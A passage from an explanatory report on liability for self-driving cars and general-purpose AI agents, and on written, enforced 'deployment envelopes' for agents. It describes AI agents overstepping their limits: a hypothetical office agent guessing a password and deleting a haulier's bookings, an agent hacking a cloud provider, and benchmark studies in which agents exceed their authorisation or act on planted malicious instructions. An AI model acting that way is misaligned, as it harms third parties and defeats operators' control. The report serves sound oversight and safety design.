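UN Regulation 157 partly addresses the problem of sleeping drivers by requiring the car to look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If the car can't confirm at least two of these signs within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and within another 15 seconds it must issue a transition demand. With the 10-second wait, a driver who nods off could be asleep for nearly a minute before the car begins to stop. When the car issues the demand, it must also suspend any film on its built-in screen. It can't do that to the driver's own phone, and Zhang and colleagues found in their review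 that handheld devices slow people down.

All of this concerns a user who has received a demand to take over. If the car doesn't detect the end of its domain, it issues no demand, and the user has to notice the exit while lawfully looking at something else. Even under German law, users are expected to notice only when the exit is obvious.

### The Tempe crash

A natural solution is to ask the person to watch the road the whole time. Uber paid people to do this in its test cars.

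On the night of 18 March 2018, one of those cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise Uber's experimental system. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict where she was going. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it for pedestrians away from crossings.

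Uber had also made the software wait one second before responding to an emergency, because it kept reacting to hazards that weren't there. The Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact.

The board concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of the people in its cars. Uber had recently reduced the crew of each car from two to one, although people are known to lose concentration when they supervise a machine that rarely requires intervention.

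In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury weighed Vasquez's conduct against Uber's.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic.

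The argument fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez could have braked at any moment and had agreed to watch the road but wasn't watching it, so few people would call that blame misplaced. But Vasquez did not choose the one-second delay, the single-person crew or software that did not account for a pedestrian in the middle of the road. The criminal law punished only the decision that was easy to see on video from inside the car. The Uber case is therefore better evidence that other parties can escape blame than that Vasquez was innocent.

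A better list of conditions would not have warned Vasquez either. The car was on a road that Uber used for testing, on a dry night, at an ordinary speed. The unmet condition was an unwritten assumption about where people cross, the kind of traffic behaviour that WMG found missing from the UN's definition. A supervisor who knew about that assumption would have had a reason to watch the roadside more closely.

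### Who can notice which exit

The table is a rough judgement based on the rules, events and experiments above. "Person in the seat" means a Level 3 user who has not yet received a transition demand and may be looking elsewhere.

| What changes | The car | The person in the seat | The company running a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motorway ends | Yes, well in advance | Usually, but perhaps late | Yes, when planning the route |
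| Snow or fog begins | Often, but not precisely | Only when it becomes obvious | Often, from forecasts |
| Lane markings fade | Usually | Rarely | Only if earlier trips reported it |
| Water covers the road | The surface, but not always the depth | Rarely in time | The areas at risk, from forecasts |
| Signals fail across a city | One junction at a time | One junction at a time | Yes |
| People cross where the software doesn't expect them | Not reliably | Rarely in time | Only after earlier incidents |

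A private user can fairly bear some of the loss for starting a feature on a road that was plainly wrong for it, or for ignoring a demand to take over that left enough time to respond. Little else in that column is a fair basis for holding them responsible. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road and could notice most of these changes, but may not know which of them matter to the software.

A fleet company has information that no single car has, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for forecasts, staffing and the reports from its vehicles. If it learns that a road floods, it has no excuse for sending another car there the next day.

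The maker should usually be liable when a car leaves its design domain and neither the user nor the fleet company could have noticed. The maker may object that its sensors could not have detected the change either. That objection is strong for a sudden, unpredictable event, such as a burst water main in dry weather, but weak for a flood during a storm, because the maker could have kept the car off that road until the water went down.

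## What current law says about AI agents that have no fixed domain

Waymo could keep its cars away from places likely to flood because it knew roughly where they would be. The maker of a general-purpose AI agent knows much less about how its customers will use it. Suppose a garden centre subscribes to an agent sold as "an assistant for everyday office work" and uses it for months to sort email. One day the manager asks it to rearrange plant deliveries, tells it to check before doing anything drastic, and goes home. The agent can't get into the haulier's booking system, so it guesses a password, moves the garden centre's slots and deletes several other customers' bookings, which costs the haulier £20,000.

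This is a business version of a hypothetical case in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In the original, a user asks an agent to sign up for a popular class at midnight, and the agent hacks a cloud provider to get the user's details.

A court could compare the road a car was on with a list of the conditions it was designed for, but the garden centre's agent has no such list. Rearranging deliveries is probably "everyday office work", as is nearly everything else done in an office. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the foundation models behind such agents with older, narrow models, each of which might drive a car or diagnose diseases but not both.

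No public authority approves the conditions in which a general-purpose agent may work, either. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act also requires a single company to answer for how each authorised car drives, whereas several firms usually share control of an agent. The table uses IMDA's account to show who controls what in the garden centre case.

| Party | What it controls | What it might have done |
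|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and built-in safeguards | Trained the model not to break into systems, and disclosed how often it still tried |
| Tool provider | The software that lets the agent click and type | Perhaps blocked some actions, though the tool itself worked properly |
| Agent builder | How the model, tools and approval steps fit together | Made the agent ask before using a new login |
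| Garden centre (operator) | The task, the instructions and the agent's access | Withheld access the agent didn't need, and checked on it |

The model developer has the most influence over how the agent behaves but knows the least about what it will do for customers. The garden centre knows the task but can't change the model. A car maker, by contrast, both designs the driving system and decides which roads it is for.

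### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The nearest legal equivalent to an operational design domain is the "intended purpose" in Article 3 of the EU AI Act. This is the use that the provider (roughly, the maker) intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The maker therefore sets the agent's limits, much as a car maker sets a car's. But because sales material counts, a maker that advertises an agent for screening job applicants will struggle to argue that recruitment was not an intended purpose.

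The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk AI systems must assess the risks of such misuse. The new Product Liability Directive uses a similar idea to decide whether a product is defective.

Article 26 requires a business that deploys a high-risk system to monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and take appropriate measures to use it according to the instructions. This supports holding operators responsible for use outside the stated limits, but only for high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Arranging plant deliveries is not on the list, so Article 26 would not apply to the garden centre.

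Suppose the manager asks the same agent to choose the best of 40 job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under Article 25, a business that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, even if the system is general-purpose. The garden centre would then have a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, which few garden centres seem likely to carry out for 40 applications.

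The original maker must cooperate with the new provider and supply the information it needs. But the maker doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A maker can easily add that sentence, and doing so could leave the garden centre with duties that only the maker has the information to perform.

The garden centre could reply that it didn't change anything. If the maker sold the agent for all office work, the intended purpose already included recruitment, and the maker was the provider all along. This seems the better reading when a maker advertises a product for everything and then excludes the difficult uses in its terms. An exclusion would be more convincing if it were clear and customers saw it when they set up the agent.

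Articles 25 and 26 do not apply yet. Article 3 has applied since February 2025, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026, through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in the listed areas, and that date covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 25 and 26. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope.

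Even then, the Act will mainly lead to fines and orders from regulators, not compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or data used for business, so the haulier would need to bring a claim under national law.

### Usage policies as a domain written by the maker

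Developers also set limits by contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, housing, insurance, medicine and financial activities. This rule looks a little like a domain, since permission depends on the kind of task and on whether a person checks the result. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly combines universal prohibitions with extra requirements for high-risk uses and guidelines for agents.

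A car's domain lists the kinds of road it is designed for, so a car on any other kind has left its domain. A usage policy mostly lists what is forbidden and allows everything else, which means an agent can do an unlisted task without breaking a rule. The policy can therefore show only that the developer didn't object to the task, not that the task was suitable.

The limits can also be hard to interpret. For OpenAI, high-stakes actions include any that "materially affect" a person's rights, safety or "other consequential interests" in the listed areas. Refusing somebody a mortgage qualifies, and paying a small supplier three weeks late may qualify too if the supplier was relying on the money. The manager of a garden centre has to make that judgement, much as the driver has to decide whether the rain is heavy.

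OpenAI once had something closer to an approval system. According to its policy changelog, the 2021 version was called "Use case guidelines" and included uses that OpenAI would almost always approve. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and the next month it stopped asking them to register their applications. Instead, it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

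OpenAI may grant exceptions for some otherwise prohibited uses. Each exception applies "only to the approved partner, use, and conditions", which is very similar to the authorised locations and circumstances in the UK's vehicle law. This suggests that a company can approve a small number of sensitive uses in detail, even if it can't do so for every business. But OpenAI decides when to grant an exception and can rewrite the policy, whereas a public authority has to authorise a self-driving car.

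The contract can make the customer responsible for more than the tasks it chose. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through the customer's own application. If the agent builder is OpenAI's customer, it would be responsible to OpenAI for how the garden centre uses the agent. The builder would probably put a similar clause in its own terms, making the garden centre responsible to the builder for that use.

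None of this binds the haulier, because a contract normally binds only the parties to it. The terms may decide whether the garden centre or the agent builder bears the loss in the end, but they can't take away any claim the haulier has against either of them. Even between the parties, statutes in both Singapore and the UK restrict clauses that exclude liability for negligence.

IMDA's working group worried that every firm in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the end user bore all of it. In its hypothetical case, the agent builder warns in its terms that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" and that users remain responsible for them. This kind of warning should carry very little weight, because users can obey it only by not using the agent at all, whereas a driver can obey "motorways only" and still drive.

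### How courts and legislatures have treated these limits

#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision concerns a fairly simple chatbot on Air Canada's website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site correctly stated that they had to apply before travelling, and the airline refused Moffatt's claim.

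Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that idea, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

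The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was doing the job Air Canada had given it. But the reasoning also works for unlisted tasks. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was reliable and another wasn't. A customer has even less chance of knowing which questions a company meant its chatbot to answer. If the garden centre sets up a chatbot to give its opening hours, and the chatbot promises a refund on dead roses, the garden centre should usually be responsible for that promise too.

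Courts may find it harder to decide what an operator intended when its software does something nobody planned. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case about trading software that sold cryptocurrency at around 250 times the market rate after a technical fault at the exchange. The exchange argued that the trades were an obvious mistake and that it could reverse them. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held the exchange to the trades. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but an agent may make a choice that neither its builder nor its operator considered, so examining their state of mind may reveal nothing.

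#### Raine v. OpenAI

A California lawsuit concerns a use that the developer had expressly forbidden. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. One of their claims is strict product liability. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a Minnesota law journal article, they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

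OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 response, quoted by Futurism, it argued that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It pointed to terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

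Like the ban on snow in the delivery robot's manual, these terms are evidence that the company foresaw the use. The reminders also suggest that the system often detected what the conversations were about, just as Tesla's car recorded each time its driver stopped paying attention. OpenAI can fairly reply that it responded by directing the user to help. The court would then have to decide whether that was enough or whether the system should have ended the conversations or alerted somebody, and the prohibition in the terms doesn't settle that.

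No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 further suits in a single week of October, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs.

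OpenAI makes a related argument in a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told a federal court that it could not have known what the attacker planned. This may be a stronger defence than the one in *Raine*, because courts are reluctant to hold a company responsible for somebody else's crime.

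These cases are about conversations rather than actions, and the person accused of misuse in *Raine* was a child, not a business. A ruling for the parents would therefore give little guidance on whether a garden centre can blame a developer. If the misuse defence succeeded, however, developers would have a strong reason to add prohibitions to their terms instead of improving their systems.

#### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

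A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under that law, neither the garden centre nor the makers could escape liability by arguing that the agent guessed the password on its own.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, though. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. The garden centre could argue that nobody would expect an office assistant to break into a haulier's system, which is close to the banned defence that the agent acted autonomously. Courts will have to distinguish real arguments about foreseeability from restatements of that defence. They could ask for evidence of what the defendant knew, such as test results or earlier incidents.

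The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by treating AI systems as products under federal law and letting people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with the businesses that deploy their systems. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

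As introduced, the bill would make a deployer liable as a developer would be if it substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. That wouldn't cover the garden centre, which used an office assistant for an office task. A business that asked the agent to do something its developer had clearly ruled out would be more likely to be liable. The bill therefore gives developers a reason to state clear limits, but also to rule out as many uses as possible.

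### Who would pay for an unlisted task?

#### Existing negligence law

Most of IMDA's working group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, although victims would find those cases slow and expensive to prove. The group included lawyers, academics and officials, as well as staff from OpenAI, Meta and Google, but apparently nobody from a consumer organisation. The group's paper makes no policy recommendations, and members disagreed on several points.

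The group thought that an operator's duty of care could include choosing a suitable use. Under that rule, whether it is careless to give an agent an unlisted task depends on how risky the task looks and what precautions the operator takes. The garden centre was probably careful enough, because it gave an office assistant an ordinary task and told it to ask first. Its position would be weaker if it had given the agent every password in the company.

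The haulier might have a stronger claim against the makers, but it would have to show that they owed a duty to a stranger, and courts often refuse to impose one for purely financial loss. It would also have to find out what went wrong. The agent's written reasoning might show that it had retained the instruction to ask but ignored it because the manager had gone home. That would be useful evidence, but IMDA warns that such reasoning doesn't always accurately record why a model acted.

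Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than it looks, because courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. A company that runs a trading agent may not expect the agent to steal from other people's accounts, but it can expect the agent to lose money. The builder of an office agent with access to other firms' systems could foresee that the agent might disrupt those firms' business, even if the builder never imagined that it would guess a password.

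Some members of the group went further and argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so everyone should accept the risk. This argument is too broad, because it would make every conceivable harm foreseeable. But a firm that decides to give an agent more freedom can reasonably be expected to take more precautions.

Everybody may still have taken reasonable care. The haulier then gets nothing, even though it had no say in any of the decisions that led to its loss.

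#### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan wants to keep negligence as the main basis for developers' liability but make it easier for victims to prove. Under this proposal, when a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly falls short of what people may legitimately expect, a court should let the jury decide the case without further proof that the developer was careless. Developers would also owe a duty of care for financial and emotional harm when a model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing.

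This would help the haulier a lot. A person who guessed a password and deleted bookings would probably be committing a crime, so the haulier's claim against the model developer could go to a jury. Nobody would have to decide whether deliveries were on a list, because the agent shouldn't break into other people's systems whatever its task.

The rule helps less when an agent is merely incompetent. Suppose it had logged in properly and sent two lorries to the same loading bay. That doesn't resemble a crime, so the haulier would have to show that the agent clearly fell short of legitimate expectations. Those depend on what the maker led customers to expect, and the maker may not have created any particular expectations about a task it didn't list.

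Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it takes better account of benefits to people who don't pay for them. Suppose an agent's work is worth £30 to the customer and £50 to other people, and causes £40 of expected harm however careful the developer is, for a net gain to society of £40. Under strict liability, the developer would owe £40 but could charge the customer no more than £30, so it would stop offering the work. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing and can keep offering it.

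The argument depends on those outside benefits. Without them, society would lose £10 and negligence law would not prevent the loss. An agent that repairs free software may benefit thousands of strangers, but one that rearranges plant deliveries mostly benefits the garden centre. For ordinary office work, the argument is a fairly weak reason to spare the developer.

Ramakrishnan also accepts that liability of any kind can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since their own findings could become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks courts alone are not enough and governments need to regulate developers in advance.

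#### Treating agents like other products

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI disrupts the law much less than many scholars assume. For example, proving that an agent caused a loss is similar to proving that bad medical treatment harmed a patient who might not have recovered anyway. Herbosch recommends adjusting existing law, and distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI from those exposed to it without a choice. On that basis, the haulier should have a stronger claim against the makers than the garden centre.

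Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, the haulier would then not have to propose a better design. But the missing domain would still be a problem for unlisted tasks. Data that is adequate for sorting email may be inadequate for planning deliveries, so a court would have to decide what the agent was for before it could call the data inadequate. IMDA similarly notes that how much data a model needs depends on its task.

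Herbosch also limited the article to systems that perform "specific, targeted tasks". That is no longer a good description of the agents that businesses use, so the comparison with ordinary products is less reassuring than it was.

#### Strict liability for developers

Some scholars would hold developers liable even if they were careful. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who defends strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by AI models, and Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the insurance proposals discussed earlier. Weil would add punitive damages in some smaller cases that could have been much worse, because a developer that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for it.

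The haulier's £20,000 is not a catastrophe, so Henson's argument wouldn't obviously help the haulier. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay the haulier whether or not anyone had listed deliveries as a task. The developer could then try to recover part of the money from the agent builder, or from the garden centre if the garden centre had been careless. IMDA's group considered making one firm pay first, much as the UK does with motor insurers, but thought it would be difficult to decide which firm.

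Developers who invest in safety would pay less under strict liability, because safer agents cause fewer losses. Some members' objection that it would treat these developers the same as those who don't invest in safety is therefore unpersuasive. Their worry about open-ended liability is more serious, because so many businesses may rely on the same faulty model.

The group discussed several ways to limit liability. One was to confine strict liability to specific high-risk uses, but somebody would have to list them, and any unlisted task would again fall outside the rule. Another was to limit liability by how far the harm had spread. The haulier could claim because the agent had acted directly on its system, but a florist whose delivery the haulier then missed could not. This would be harsh on the florist, but a court could apply the limit without knowing the agent's intended purpose.

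## How a deployment envelope for an AI agent could be written and enforced

A deployment envelope is a written and enforced statement of the tasks, tools, permissions and conditions within which an agent may act. The garden centre's manager told the agent to check before doing anything drastic, but nobody had defined "drastic" or blocked the agent's access to the haulier's booking system, both of which an envelope could have done.

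A general-purpose agent has no fixed domain, so its limits have to come from the particular use, and the operator usually has to write some of them. That role matters in deciding who should pay when the agent crosses a limit.

### Carrying the idea over from cars

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, first issued by the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its safety across all of them. Khlaaf would instead give each intended use its own operational design domain and risk assessment. The description of each domain covers the application, the people involved, the points where the system takes in data or acts, the protected characteristics of those it may affect (such as age or disability), and the assets at risk. An agent that sorts the garden centre's email and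 one that shortlists its job applicants would need separate assessments, even if they were the same product.

This method can find risks, but it doesn't stop an agent from straying into another use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, are more concerned with stopping it and propose very small domains, or "micro-ODDs", each with its own backup guard that engineers can build and check by conventional methods. In heavy traffic, a car's guard might be a forward radar that triggers emergency braking. On a fast road, it might be a camera that looks further ahead and slows the car. A single guard for both would intervene too often or too crudely.

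A detector has to recognise which small domain the car is in and select the matching guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is simple enough that it might not need AI. That is plausible when a car has to tell a traffic jam from an open road, but much less so when an AI agent has to tell a complaint from a legal claim.

The most complete proposal for agents comes from banking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that a bank state four things about each agent: how much it does without a person, the domain it works in, which actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The draft lists 52 candidate uses in finance, such as mortgage origination and complaint handling. Under the proposal, an agent should recognise when a request falls outside its domain and then halt, refuse or escalate, as its profile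 specifies. For example, a market research agent should refuse to deal with margin calls.

A bank can assert a profile without testing it, test it in-house, or have an independent assessor test it. In each case the profile can turn out to be false, for instance if the agent keeps working after leaving its domain. A profile as vague as "suitable for everyday office work" would be hard to prove false.

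*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the think tank Interface, sorts agents into five levels of autonomy, from narrow tasks under close supervision to open-ended tasks with very little supervision. Drawing on the UK's vehicle legislation, it would move liability from the user towards the developer as the user's control decreases. Interface acknowledges that agents, unlike self-driving cars, have no public authorisation system, and concludes that users must take more care in choosing an agent.

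Levels of autonomy help a court decide who could have intervened, but not whether the agent should have been handling the case at all, so an envelope needs to cover more than autonomy.

### What a refund agent's envelope would list

Suppose an online shop selling furniture and household goods uses an agent to answer customers' emails and pay refunds of up to £200 per case. The shop is the operator. One firm built the agent using another firm's model. The table shows what the envelope might contain. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for planning how an organisation deploys agents, includes many of the same headings in its "Agent Operating Envelope".

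| Part of the envelope | Limit for the refund agent | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Late, missing or faulty goods, but not injuries or legal claims | Mostly the model's judgement |
| Tools | Look up an order, reply to the customer, issue a refund | Access controls |
| Permissions | No power to change orders, prices or its own limits | Access controls |
| Data | Only the orders and messages of the customer in the case | Access controls |
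| People affected | Refunds only to the card that paid; care with anyone vulnerable | Payment software for the card, judgement for the rest |
| Spending | £200 per case and £5,000 a day | Payment software |
| Reversibility | Each refund waits an hour before the money leaves | Payment software |
| Expiry | Three months, or sooner if the model changes | Access controls |

The limits need careful wording even when software enforces them. If "case" means an email conversation, a customer owed nothing could get £600 by writing three times about the same sofa, so the payment software should count refunds by order. The daily limit matters too, because without it 500 emails in a day could cost the shop £100,000 even if no refund exceeded £200.

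Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. The classes range from reading a file to changing access rights or creating other agents. They treat moving funds as irreversible and contacting a customer as hard to reverse. The one-hour wait makes the refund easier to undo, but the shop might also want to delay some of the emails, because an ill-judged apology can cost more than £200.

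### What software can enforce

Access controls are ordinary permissions that determine which accounts can open which files or use which functions. They work the same way however the model interprets its instructions. If the payment service rejects refunds above £200, the agent can't issue a refund of £201, even if it misinterprets the rule or generates a good argument for ignoring it.

Cuneo and colleagues recommend this kind of independent enforcement for important prohibitions wherever it is feasible, because filters that inspect an agent's text can miss things. In their fictional example of a bank's bill-paying assistant, the customer approves the exact payee, amount and date on the bank's own screen, and the payment service checks the payment against that approval. Any change needs a new approval, and the agent has no password that would let it skip the check. The design is sensible,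 but Cuneo and colleagues haven't tested their method in a real deployment.

Fixed permissions work less well for an agent that does many different jobs. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an assistant that may have to refund someone in the morning and summarise an inbox in the afternoon. If its permissions always include sending money, a malicious email could trigger a theft while it summarises the inbox. If they never do, the assistant can't make the refund.

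Sapien, a system built mostly at Google, writes a new policy for each task. A language model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and turns them into rules about which actions may follow which. To send a refund, for example, the assistant must first list recent transactions. It can then send money only if the recipient and the amount both appear on the list. A separate program checks every action against these rules.

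Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checking whether the policies would still allow the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one set of tasks and 62–85% on another with longer tasks, where a plain list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without restrictions. Because some attacks remained possible, an agent that handles money still needs a spending limit.

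Sapien would be harder for the shop to use for two reasons. A vague request produces a loose policy, as Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge. Sapien also treats whoever sets the task as trusted, but a refund agent's tasks arrive in emails from strangers. The policy would have to come from the shop's standing instructions, and the agent would have to treat each email as information rather than a command.

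Some limits are also hard to write as code. A program can compare a refund with the price of a kettle, but it can't easily tell whether a photograph shows a broken one. For questions like this, Sapien can use another language model to give a yes-or-no answer, which narrows the judgement but still leaves it to a model.

### What happens at the edge

A refund agent that reaches a limit can usually leave the case alone and pass it to a person, which is safer than stopping in traffic, as a self-driving car may have to do when it leaves its domain. But the agent may reach a limit halfway through an action. If the connection fails just after it issues a refund, it won't get confirmation that the payment went through. Cuneo and colleagues would require the system to check the payment record instead of paying again, and to block new payments if it can't keep reliable records.

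Passing cases to staff works only if there are enough staff to handle them, as Waymo found when its cars' requests piled up during the San Francisco power cut. A backlog of emails is less disruptive than cars blocking junctions, but a customer without a working cooker may still not want to wait a week for a reply.

Sapien reports a blocked action to the agent, not to a person, so that the agent can correct itself. This works well for a mistyped order number, but if the agent keeps looking for ways to pay more than £200, someone at the shop should know.

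Human approval can also become a formality. Hsu and colleagues would treat an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if staff approve all its proposals without reading them. They suggest measuring how long approvals take and how often staff edit or reject a proposal. They would also plant harmless mistakes, blocked before they take effect, to see whether staff notice.

New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by CFA UK. This rises to over 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it differently rather than less.

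The log should record what the agent attempted separately from what happened. An agent's message that it has sent a refund doesn't prove that the money moved, so the log should include the payment record too. For each refund, the log should also list the order, the amount, any approval, and the versions of the model and the rules. It should show who last changed the limits, since that may determine whether the shop or the builder pays for a mistake.

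### How often agents respect limits on their own

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured what agents do when nothing blocks them. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. In one task, an agent was supposed to read a forum for help with a programming error, but not to post there from the user's account. In every task, the agent could finish without overstepping and could ask a simulated user for guidance.

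The tests combined four models with three kinds of agent software and two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents overstepped their limits in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so completing it did not mean that an agent had stayed within its limits.

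In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). An envelope that guards only against attackers would therefore miss much of the overstepping. The agents were also not significantly more careful when overstepping would directly harm someone's safety or privacy.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not explain the difference, because agents may ask more readily on some tasks than on others. The simulated user also refused every improper proposal, which a busy shop manager might not do. But an agent that never asks gives the manager no chance to refuse, and one of the models asked in only 8.3% of its runs.

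These rates don't measure everyday use, since the tasks came from known failures. *ScopeBench* (2026) puts agents under even more pressure, with 30 security tests in which the goal lies outside the permitted area. The agent must either fail or break the rules, so the rates are an upper bound. A judge that read the full records found 331 further violations in runs where the agent never submitted an answer. A business that checks only finished work would miss violations like these.

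The closest evidence for a refund agent comes from customer support. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 500 simulated conversations based on real workflows from Dialpad, a business phone company. A simple program checked whether each agent had used the required tools, recovered from any attempt to use an unavailable one, and reached an end point. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 90.6% of the time. Its pass rate fell to 45% on average when AI judges also considered whether it had followed the workflow, respected its guardrails, avoided inventing actions and handed over appropriately.

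About half of the conversations that passed the program's checks therefore failed on something that needed judgement. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and the judges' pass rates ranged widely, from 33.8% to 58.6%. The model also scored much better for respecting guardrails than for following the workflow, so many of the failures were probably missed steps rather than forbidden actions. A shop that looked only at the simple checks would still greatly overestimate the agent's performance.

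#### When to ask for help

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares the expected cost of an agent acting alone with the cost of asking a person for help. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a mistake. The agent should hand over to a person when this is more than the cost of asking, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake). If asking takes £4 of staff time and a wrong refund costs £80, the agent should act only when it is at least 95% likely to be right.

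DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to hand over the decision when the likely accuracy reached about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at about 91%. A refund agent with the lower threshold would usually pay when it had a 60% chance of being right, accepting an expected loss of £32 to save £4. The models were also overconfident in 66% of the model-condition combinations tested.

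Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training made a small model almost perfect when it was given the likely accuracy, but it scored about 84% without it. A shop won't have this figure on the first day, but it can estimate it by checking a sample of the agent's refunds.

### Four ways past a £200 limit

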